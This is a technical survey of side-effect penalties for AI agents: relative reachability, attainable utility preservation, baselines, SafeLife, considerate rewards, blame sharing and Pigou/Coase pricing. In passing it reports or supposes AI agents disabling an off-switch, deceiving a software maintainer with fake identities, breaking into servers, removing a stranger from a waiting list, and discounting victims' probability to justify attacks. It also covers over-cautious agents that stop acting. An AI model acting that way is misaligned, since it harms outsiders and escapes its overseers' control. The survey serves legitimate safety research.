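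A penalty allows an agent to make an irreversible change when the reward for the task outweighs the damage. A ban on such changes would be simpler, but it would prevent the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. Suppose breaking some eggs and breaking a vase each have a deviation of 0.1, and β is 100, so the penalty for each is 10 points. The agent would still make an omelette that earns 50 points, but it would not break the vase to take a shortcut that gains 1 point.

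The drawback of this flexibility is that a penalty weight low enough to let the cook break eggs for an omelette may also let an agent break into a stranger's server when that is the only way to reach its flag. Neither can get the reward without causing the damage.

### Relative reachability

One obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Under this measure, the penalty reaches its maximum once the agent does anything irreversible, because it can no longer return. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore the same as for breaking one, so after the first the agent has no reason to spare the rest.

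Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* takes every possible state into account, including those that have nothing to do with the baseline:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here R(x, y) is the *reachability* of state y from state x. If the quickest route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can't reach has a reachability of 0. The "max" means that the formula counts only losses of reachability. The formula gives the average amount by which the agent has made other states harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline.

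For example, a room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible arrangements. If γ is 1, only permanent losses count. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of the four arrangements, so the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and the deviation is 0.75.

The penalty grows with each broken vase, but by less each time. In a room with many vases, the tenth breakage adds less than 0.001. An average that treats all states alike can therefore give large-scale destruction a surprisingly small penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could correct for this, but someone would have to supply those values.

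### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own scoring rule, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most that the agent could expect to score on that goal from now on if it took action a first. The method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, compares this with doing nothing:

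penalty = sum over goals of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ sum over goals of Qᵢ(nothing)

The weight λ has the same role as β. The division makes the penalty independent of the units used to score the goals. Suppose an agent that does nothing could score 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, and breaking a machine would reduce the 10 to 7. The penalty is 3, and dividing it by 16, the sum of the two original scores, gives about 0.19. With λ at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, the agent loses about 0.13 points.

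The auxiliary goals were generated at random. The proposed explanation for why they still protect a machine is that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that involves it, including goals that no designer thought of. In one of the test grids, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

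AUP also penalises the agent for becoming *more* able to achieve its auxiliary goals. This is meant to deter the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If humans are about to switch it off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty for losses alone would allow it. The same feature ought to penalise an agent for taking control of other people's servers, since they increase what it can do. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that AUP also penalises improvements that people would welcome.

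### A worked example with three baselines

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of measure. The following example combines two of Krakovna and colleagues' grids.

A robot stands in the middle row of a three-by-three grid. The top and bottom rows are conveyor belts. The run lasts ten steps, and on each step the robot can lift an item off a belt, put one back or do nothing. The top belt carries a plate of sushi to a customer, who eats it on step 3. The bottom belt carries a vase, which falls off the end and breaks on step 3. The robot earns 10 points the first time it lifts the vase off the belt.

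The two auxiliary goals are having an intact vase and having a plate of sushi. Each is worth 1 while it is still possible and 0 once it is not. The deviation is the average absolute difference from the baseline, so a difference in one goal counts as 0.5. The weight is 1.

The robot's score depends on which baseline the designer picks:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the grid as it was before the run.
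- The *inaction* baseline is the grid as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the grid as it would be if the robot had done nothing on this step only. The comparison lets both belts run on to the end, so that it includes later effects.

| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase on step 1, then do nothing | 6 | 6 | **9.5** |
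| Rescue the vase, then take the sushi on step 2 | **10** | 2 | 9 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back on step 2, so that it breaks on step 4 | 2.5 | **9.5** | 9 |
| Do nothing | −8 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot loses 0.5 points for the eaten sushi on each of the eight steps from 3 to 10, even though the customer ate it. The robot avoids losing these 4 points by taking the sushi away from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. An agent with such a penalty on a real network might have a reason to stop strangers from deleting their own files.

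With the inaction baseline, the robot gets no penalty when the sushi is eaten, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But if the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken at step 3, so from then on the robot loses 0.5 points for every step that the vase it was supposed to save stays intact. Its best plan, known as *offsetting*, is to collect the 10 points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

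With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. Rescuing the vase incurs a penalty of 0.5. Taking the sushi or putting the vase back would add another 0.5 and earn no reward, so the robot does neither.

Changing the weight β would not fix the other two baselines. With the starting-state baseline, taking the sushi raises the robot's score by 4β, which is a gain at any β above zero. If the robot lost 1 point for the effort of lifting the plate, it would leave the customer alone only when β was below 0.25, and a penalty that weak would protect little else.

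### Delayed effects and the meaning of "nothing"

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it, for an agent that estimates the consequences of its actions before taking them. But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing on that step would not have saved it. The penalty therefore has to include an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on.

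Even with a perfect forecast, the penalty can fail to prevent damage. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. From then on, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. AUP would even penalize closing the door, because saving the vase is also a change.

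"Doing nothing" may also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash it would cause by doing nothing is worse. They suggest comparing the agent with one that follows the road, but designers would need a different default for every kind of task. Slides from a talk published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) list how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question.

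### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for caring about side effects. After the current task, people may want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in the vase. The agent therefore gets a bonus for leaving possible future tasks achievable:

bonus = β × average over future tasks i of γ^nᵢ

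Here nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from the state it leaves behind. Krakovna and colleagues treat reaching each possible state as a future task and give all of these tasks the same probability, instead of trying to guess what people will want.

On its own, this bonus encourages the agent to interfere. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent earns a larger bonus if the customer never gets it. The 2020 paper offers a formal test for such incentives. The test removes the reward for the current task, leaving only the bonus, and checks whether any course of action earns more than the default course, such as doing nothing. If one does, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere.

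To remove that reason, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only once both have finished. If the reference agent needs mᵢ steps, the bonus becomes:

bonus = β × average over future tasks i of γ^max(nᵢ, mᵢ)

With γ = 0.9, an agent that holds on to the sushi and could serve it in one step earns 0.9 for that future task under the first formula. Under the second, it earns nothing, because the reference agent let the customer eat the sushi and so can never complete the task. If the reference agent could reach a vase in four steps, the real agent can earn at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, for that task. It earns the full amount if it leaves the vase within four steps' reach and nothing if it breaks the vase. Moving the vase closer does not increase the reward.

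Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with this change, doing nothing earns at least as large a bonus as any other course of action if the environment has no randomness. In such an environment, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Random events make it harder to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock it over, and it should not break the vase itself when the person wouldn't. The penalty must therefore be based on what would have happened on that particular occasion, not on an average. Replaying the same random events without the agent is possible in a simulator but not in the real world.

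The reference agent does nothing from the start of the run, so this method uses the inaction baseline and brings back the risk of offsetting. The 2020 paper shares four of its five authors with the 2018 paper, which favoured the stepwise baseline. The 2020 paper instead argues that some offsetting is good, because closing the door behind you undoes the effect of opening it.

They suggest that designers prevent the bad kind by rewarding a result for as long as it lasts. If the robot in the worked example earned 1 point for every step the vase was off the belt, then under the inaction baseline it would score 10 − 4 = 6 for rescuing the vase and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for rescuing it and putting it back. This works only if the designers get this part of the task reward right.

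### What happened in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids. In four of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth, Offset, it earned 1 point for rescuing a vase. The researchers also kept a performance score hidden from the agent and subtracted 2 points from it if the agent caused the side effect. The AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary goals.

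| Grid | What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescue a vase, then put it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

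Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better results in the table to design choices other than the measure itself. Their version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. When they gave AUP the inaction baseline, it failed Offset too. When they made it count only losses, it failed Correction, and with a starting-state baseline it failed both Correction and Interference. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same design choices as AUP.

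The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, failed the Correction test. When λ was above 1, no agent of this kind ended a run by reaching the goal, because finishing a run makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the agent earns 1 point for the goal but loses λ points.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the baselines and measures, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). On two grids, badly designed penalties did worse than no penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid, but relative reachability with a starting-state baseline scored 0 on the sushi grid, and most versions with an inaction baseline scored 0 on the vase grid. On a third grid, where the agent had to move a box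 without wedging it in a corner, the agent with no penalty scored 0, while relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1 with every baseline.

These results show the penalties at their best, because the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty on each grid and kept the one that did best on the true performance score, which the agent could not see. Nobody has such a score for the real internet, and anyone who did could train the agent on it directly.

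The 2020 experiments gave the first indication of how well the calculations scale to larger problems. An exact version of the future-task method avoided all side effects in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, but ran out of memory when a third box and a third coin were added. An agent using a neural network to approximate the calculation could handle the larger puzzle, but caused 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

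### SafeLife

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a grid with a thousand states needs a million values. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of game levels with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, simple rules determine whether each cell on a grid lives or dies, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. The benchmark's first agents were good at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

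Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which did not affect the task reward. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked without the agent.

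Learning thirty random goals would have taken far too long in an environment of this size, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number. The goal was to raise this number, which had no particular meaning and did not single out green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning how to raise it, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

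| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

That is a good result for a penalty that contained no information about what to protect. Reward fell on only one of the four tasks, which also eases the usual worry that safety must reduce performance.

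The researchers also tried a simpler method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the tasks where little changed on its own, this method prevented more side effects than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward. This fits the theory of baselines, because comparing against the starting state penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause.

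Turner and colleagues gradually raised the penalty weight, λ, to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They could not fully explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, since more goals had helped in the small grids. They also warned that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning to avoid them, which matters if it can affect anything real during training.

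### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person, occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much an agent can influence its surroundings, which is close to what AUP tracks, but uses the estimate to evaluate agents rather than to penalise them.

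When training does include penalties, they are usually for specific violations that a program can check. *RLVP* (2026) found that agents trained on such a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, achieved nothing in any run. Turner and colleagues saw the same collapse in SafeLife when λ was too high. *RLVP* recommends relying on the task reward as the main source of learning and using the penalty only to guide it.

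*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied harm to absent people. Agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository and were supposed to send certain changes to a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents began making these changes for one another as favours, some of which broke an absent team's work. On tasks designed to make this likely, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed the absent team, although every one of these changes had a safe alternative.

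Some researchers want to extend AUP to whole groups of agents. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes preserving a human supervisor's options for intervening, whereas AUP preserves the agent's own options. It is a research agenda and has no results yet.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the method for language-model agents that is most similar to AUP. It keeps the formula but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other AI models. In the main test with text-based games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each available action for its value in the game, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions on criteria such as honesty and avoiding harm. The penalty is the total difference between the Haiku scores for an action and those for a baseline action. The system picks the action with the highest value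 after subtracting λ times the penalty. It does this while the agent is running and requires no retraining.

The system raises λ after each violation and lowers it after each step without one, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a target the user has chosen. In one game, violations fell from 30.0% of steps to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. In another, they fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

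These reductions are useful, but the method penalises specified kinds of harm rather than change in general. The overseers had instructions about which kinds of harm to look for, and the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, so the system had to recognise violations before it could calculate a penalty. Caution also reduced performance more in programming. When the researchers secretly told a coding agent to write unsafe code in half of its tasks, holding unsafe submissions to 5% cut the share of tasks solved from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always choosing the most minimal solution would have solved 12.0% with no unsafe submissions.

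Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable weight with ordinary AUP, which uses a fixed weight, on a grid where the agent could harm wildlife. In summer, when animals were plentiful, AUP did 88 units of harm and the adjustable version did 61. In winter, AUP did 19 and the adjustable version did 55. Over the two runs, the adjustable version did slightly more harm, 116 units against 107. They consider the extra winter harm reasonable because the agent explored more of the grid, and that trade-off may be reasonable for the agent's owner. The method also raises λ only after it has observed a violation, so somebody has to be harmed before the agent becomes more careful.

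## What side-effect penalties miss when the harm falls on others

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) points out that relative reachability and AUP judge a change only by what the agent itself can still do afterwards. That works for a vase, because an agent that breaks it loses the use of it too. But if a change badly harms an outsider without limiting what the agent can do, the penalty may be close to zero.

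### Copied data

In a hypothetical example, a company's server holds one confidential file. An agent can copy the file, erase its own copy or delete the original, and nothing else can change, so there are four possible states. Krakovna and colleagues did not test such a case, but their formula for relative reachability applies to it. With γ set to 1, the formula counts only permanent losses. An agent that copies the file can still reach all four states, because it can always erase the copy, so the deviation is 0. If it deletes the original without copying it, it can reach only one of the four, and the deviation is 0.75.

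These penalties are the same whether the file contains medical records or old canteen menus. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.75 for deleting the menus and none for copying the records. Lowering γ to 0.99 raises the penalty for copying to only about 0.005.

AUP should do better with stolen passwords, since it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A password to new servers raises the scores the agent could achieve on many auxiliary goals. Medical records give it no new access, so copying them would add little to the penalty. The penalty depends on how useful the secret is to the agent, which may have little to do with what its owner loses.

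Part of the problem is what the designer includes in the state description. If it covered who knows what, publishing the records would count as irreversible, because nobody can make readers forget them. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study side effects on what people or machines know and believe, which they note standard reward functions ignore because they depend on the state of the environment. Their examples of harm include false beliefs and private information that an AI system reveals. The fake identities that Mythos 5 used on a software maintainer would fall under false beliefs, though they damaged none of his files.

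Klassen and colleagues give a robot an extra reward when it finishes its task:

extra reward = γ × α × expected value of V(h, s)

V is the total reward a human can expect to earn afterwards, h is what the human has observed, s is the true state of the world, and α sets how much weight the human gets. Separating h from s lets the formula account for false beliefs, because the human decides based on h but the consequences depend on s.

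In one of five kitchen experiments, the robot's shortest path knocked over a wet-floor sign. The floor was equally wet either way, but a human who saw no sign slipped and lost 10 points. With the extra reward, the robot avoided the sign and lost 2 points by taking a detour. The human lost nothing extra in any of the five experiments when the robot had this reward. With an ordinary reward, the human lost between 7 and 10 points in three of them and could not finish the task in a fourth. The researchers wrote the human's possible behaviour by hand, so the results show that the extra reward works when the robot has a good model of the person.

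Data theft is harder to account for. The robot sees everything in the kitchen from the start, so it has no secrets to learn. The formula also counts a changed belief only if it lowers the human's return, a limitation that Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. If somebody uses a leaked password to empty an account, the owner's return falls. But if an agent reads a patient's records and nothing further happens, the patient would still have good reason to object, yet the return stays the same unless the designer has assigned a value to privacy itself.

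### The waiting-list calculation

Suppose the gym assistant can take a place that is worth 1 to its user and 1 to the stranger who holds it. If the auxiliary goals concern only the agent's own abilities, removing the stranger may leave those abilities unchanged. The penalty is then 0, and the agent takes the place.

Relative reachability might have penalized the real removal, but only because the assistant could not put the other member back. If the booking system had allowed that, the penalty could have disappeared even if the assistant never put the member back.

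Now let the stranger's loss enter the agent's objective with weight w:

value of removing the stranger = 1 − w × 1

If the user and the stranger want the class equally, the agent removes the stranger whenever w, the weight it gives the stranger's interests relative to the user's, is below 1. At exactly 1 it is indifferent, because the user gains as much as the stranger loses. Equal weight is therefore not quite enough to make the agent respect the queue. If the user wants the class three times as much as the stranger does, w has to exceed 3.

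The other people on a real list complicate the calculation. In the Australian case, removing the person at the head of the list moved the user only from fourth to third. Suppose the first four people have an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of getting into the class. The removal then raises the user's chance by 0.2 and lowers the stranger's by 0.8, but the two people between them also gain 0.2 each, without having asked for it. If the formula adds up all the outsiders' gains and losses, these small gains offset half of the stranger's loss. The net loss is 0.4, and the agent removes the stranger whenever w is below 0.5. If the formula counts only losses, the agent does so only when w is below 0.25.

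Language-model agents have no explicit w, but their behaviour can imply one. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put five models in a computing queue with just enough capacity for their own jobs, then introduced a second AI agent that could not run anything unless the first gave up places. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to do so, followed by GPT-5.5. Across their experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for other agents when helping required it to give up less, as an agent with such a weight would.

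One model's rate of considerate behaviour in a single setting also varied by up to 75 percentage points depending on which model it was dealing with. Cassel and colleagues studied regard for AI agents, so their figures don't show how a model would treat a gym member, but if regard for people varies as much, a stranger can't rely on it.

### Discounting harm to people who may not exist

A program can calculate a penalty from the files an agent changed, regardless of whether the agent believes the target is real. An agent that estimates the harm itself will usually multiply it by the probability that the target is real. If the agent puts that probability at 2%, it counts a harm of 100 as 2 and goes ahead when it expects to gain 3.

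In this example, lowering the estimate from 5% to at most 2%, as Mythos 5 did, would cut the expected harm from 5 to at most 2, and the agent would attack instead of stopping. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 did such a calculation. But if training rewards an agent for its score after an expected-harm penalty, and the agent supplies the probability, it can raise its score by lowering its estimate of the probability that its victims exist.

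It is reasonable to count a harm of 100 as 2 when the target has a 2% chance of being real, as long as that estimate is accurate. An agent that takes this risk fifty times will hit a real target about once, so the average harm per attempt is 2. The danger comes from letting the agent choose the probability when it benefits from a low one. Making the penalty fifty times heavier would count the harm as 100 again, but a certain harm of 1 would then count as 50, and the agent might refuse useful work over trivial effects.

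A worst-case rule doesn't discount harms for being unlikely. Under the version that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe, the agent considers the worst outcome for others that has any probability above zero, so a harm of 100 counts in full whether its probability is 2% or 0.002%. The rule fails if the agent rules out a real victim altogether, and it can make the agent extremely cautious, since almost any action might hurt somebody.

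### Rewards that include other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' main method pays the agent for the prospects it leaves to others. During the task, the agent receives its ordinary reward multiplied by α₁. On the final step, it receives:

final reward = α₁ × ordinary reward + γ × α₂ × F

The two α's are *caring coefficients*, which set how much the agent cares about itself and others. F measures how well other agents can do from the state that the first one leaves behind. In the basic version:

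F = sum over possible value functions V of P(V) × V(final state)

A *value function* V gives the total reward that someone can expect from each state, and P(V) is the probability that V describes the people who come next. The first version of the rule averages a state's value over the possible value functions, weighted by P(V). The worst-case version uses the lowest of those values instead. A third version caps each value at its level in the starting state, so it counts losses but gives no credit for improvements.

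The researchers tested the basic version in a kitchen where one agent cooks after another. They compared it with an ordinary reward and with a method based on Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks, in which the agent imagines doing the next cook's task itself. Each pair of numbers lists the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
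| Ordinary | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Agent imagines itself as the next cook | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Agent considers the actual next cook | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut case, which is the most relevant to outsiders, the next cook has an allergy that the first agent doesn't have. An agent that imagines itself as the next cook cleans up in one step, which leaves the allergic cook unable to work. The considerate agent takes two steps and disinfects the kitchen. In the salt case, the same kind of agent, if tall, may leave the salt on a shelf that a shorter cook takes longer to reach.

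More concern did not always produce better results. In a separate test, raising α₂ first led the agent to return a shared key, which reduced its own reward slightly and helped the next agent greatly. At higher values, it carried materials for the next agent and lost so much reward that the two agents' average reward fell. In another test, the designers gave different outsiders different coefficients. When the coefficient for a garden's owner was 0, the agent walked through the garden. At 1 it walked around the garden, and at 10 it built a fence, which reduced its reward by 50 and forced a third agent to take a longer route.

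These agents act one after another, but the stranger is on the waiting list while the assistant is at work. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, give a formula for people who are present at the same time:

reward at each step = α₁ × own reward + sum over others of αᵢ × expected reward of person i

Setting the assistant's own coefficient to 1 and the stranger's to w in this formula gives the waiting-list calculation. The formula treats the other people's behaviour as fixed, whatever the agent does.

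In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that plan with explicit rules instead of learning by trial and error. They count a side effect as harmful if it leaves other agents unable to do something they could do before, and they compute plans that minimise such effects.

All of these methods need a good description of the people affected. In most of the 2022 experiments, the agent knew the next agent's value function for certain, but an agent on the internet usually does not. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution over value functions can lead to harm, and that different people's rewards may be on scales that are hard to compare. They also found that an agent may have an incentive never to finish, because the penalty for harming others is applied only at the end.

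### Putting the task first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, keep the task and the harm in separate scores. The agent first works out the best result it could get on the task, V*. It then minimises harm while keeping the task close to that result:

minimise expected side-effect penalty, subject to V(task) ≥ V* − δ

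The *slack*, δ, is how much task performance the user will give up to avoid side effects. In one simulation, a car loses 1 point for each square it drives at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed carries a side-effect penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. Suppose a ten-square route has three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian. The car loses 10 points if it drives fast throughout and 13 if it slows for every puddle, so a slack of 3 prevents all the splashing. With a slack of 1, the car slows only for the puddle beside the pedestrian.

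The car doesn't know in advance that splashing is penalized and has to learn this from feedback. In tests of driving and box-pushing, several kinds of human feedback greatly reduced side effects, and learning from a person's corrections required relatively few examples. When the agents could avoid all side effects, they typically needed a slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost to do so. The car learned less well when the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from its description of its surroundings. An agent whose records omit a server's owner would have the same problem.

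The penalty reflects the *user's* tolerance for side effects. If avoiding them would require too much slack (the loss in task performance allowed to reduce side effects), the user also decides how much slack to allow. A pedestrian whom a self-driving car might splash has no say in either choice, so a passenger in a hurry could accept a good deal of splashing.

Giving the task priority can also fail to protect outsiders when the agent has to harm them to complete the task. If it can move up a waiting list only by removing somebody, it will do so unless the slack covers the full value of the place. Saisubramanian and colleagues intended their method for harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic and don't prevent the agent from finishing its task. Putting the task first is sensible within those limits, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that can pass a test only by breaking into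 a company.

### Harm that several agents cause together

The penalties considered so far charge a single agent. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study harm that no agent would cause alone, such as several warehouse robots blocking a corridor that people need. A central program calculates the penalty for the group, then divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it by itself. Apart from a tiny correction term, the formulas are:

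bᵢ = ½ × (largest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty robot i could have achieved)

blameᵢ = current penalty × bᵢ ÷ sum of all the b's

Suppose two robots together cause a penalty of 10, the largest possible. The first could have reduced it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, the second only to 8. Their b values are 9 and 6, and the penalty is divided in that proportion, so the first robot receives 6 points of blame and the second receives 4. Each robot then plans again, with its task still as its first priority and reducing its share of the blame as its second.

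In a test with two real robots, this method of sharing blame reduced encounters with side-effect states from 40.33% to 10.33%. A version of the considerate reward did slightly worse than no protection, at 46.83%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to smaller joint penalties making each robot less cautious. The standard deviations were around 5 percentage points, so the slightly worse result could be chance, but the improvement from sharing blame is much too large to be. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), agents that learned to coordinate also did better than methods without collaboration in two simulated domains.

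About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the attack would probably have continued if any one of the followers had withdrawn. A rule that penalizes each agent only for the harm it could have prevented by withdrawing would therefore give those followers almost no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula, which nobody has tested on this case, always divides the whole penalty among the agents. If 700 agents shared a harm of 70 equally, each would receive a penalty of 0.1, which would deter an agent that expected to gain 0.05 from joining but not one that expected to gain 0.2.

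### Prices and limits

If a penalty puts a weight w on somebody's loss, the agent may still cause the harm when its reward is at least as large as the weighted loss. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou similarly argued that the state could use taxes to correct activities that harm others. A tax equal to the harm makes the person causing it take all of it into account. For an agent, this corresponds to setting w = 1 and measuring the harm correctly.

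A Pigouvian price is meant to prevent harm that outweighs its benefit and to allow the rest. If the place on the waiting list is worth 3 to the user and 1 to the stranger, the agent takes it and the total benefit rises by 2, but the stranger is still worse off. A government could use the revenue from a tax to compensate people who are harmed, whereas a penalty in a reward function only lowers the agent's score, so making the developer or user pay is left to liability law.

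The alternative is *constrained optimisation*, in which the agent maximises its reward within fixed limits:

- **Price:** maximise task reward − sum over outsiders of wᵢ × harmᵢ
- **Limit:** maximise task reward, subject to harmᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every outsider i

If the limit for the stranger is 0, the agent leaves the stranger's place alone whether the user gains 1 or 300. Setting a separate limit for each person also prevents the agent from concentrating harm on one person. A combined limit of 10 for ten people would let one person lose 10, while ten separate limits of 1 would allow the same total but let nobody lose more than 1. Saisubramanian and colleagues' slack is also a limit, but it protects the user's task, and outsiders are protected only as far as that limit allows.

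Watanabe (2026) argues in *The Off-Support Barrier* that with any finite penalty weight, an agent will violate a constraint if the reward for doing so is large enough. Raising the weight towards infinity doesn't solve this, because training has to estimate whether a violation has occurred, and an infinite penalty on a mistaken estimate would be disastrous. Watanabe concludes that hard limits need exact tests, such as whether an outbound network connection exists, and that the environment should enforce those limits.

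Under a limit on *expected* harm, too, a harm counts for less if the agent doubts it will happen. A 2% chance of causing a harm of 100 is an expected harm of 2, which is within a limit of 5. A rule against cancelling anyone else's reservation doesn't depend on the agent's probability estimates. But few harms are so easy to define, and a ban on causing any loss would stop a purchasing agent from placing almost any order, since each order may cost a rival supplier some revenue. Someone therefore has to decide which losses outsiders have a right to be protected from.

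The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal, because protecting one party harms the other. If the assistant spares the stranger, the user loses a place. Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining is free, the parties will trade until the place goes to whoever values it more, regardless of who had it first. The user could offer the stranger 2, and both would be better off. An assistant could easily make such an offer, and the stranger could refuse it, which isn't possible under Pigou's tax.

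Coase stressed that bargaining has costs, and for many victims of AI agents it is impossible. Mythos 5 and the owners of the 15 machines that ran its package did not know about each other. A designer who sets a penalty for breaking into such machines has to guess how much the intrusion would harm people who are never consulted. For servers and private data, a firm limit that the owner can waive is therefore safer than a penalty. A penalty makes more sense for small effects that are hard to avoid, such as slightly slower service on a public website.

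### Measures that need no list of victims

A defender of broad impact measures can reply that considerate rewards and individual limits require information that nobody has. Designers can't list every outsider an agent might meet, let alone what each one values. AUP needed no such information in the small grids or in SafeLife.

The reply holds when the outsider's loss also changes what the agent can do. Wiping a stranger's server usually removes options for the agent as well as the owner, so a broad measure can detect the damage without any information about the owner. AUP could in principle also have detected Mythos 5's access to the security company's machine, whereas a considerate reward would have needed some representation of such companies in advance.

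A penalty based on the agent's own options misses losses that leave those options intact, such as a patient's loss of privacy or a stranger's loss of a place in a queue. It is also weaker when outsiders have needs that the agent doesn't share, as the allergic cook did. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that relative reachability may also penalise changes that people welcome.

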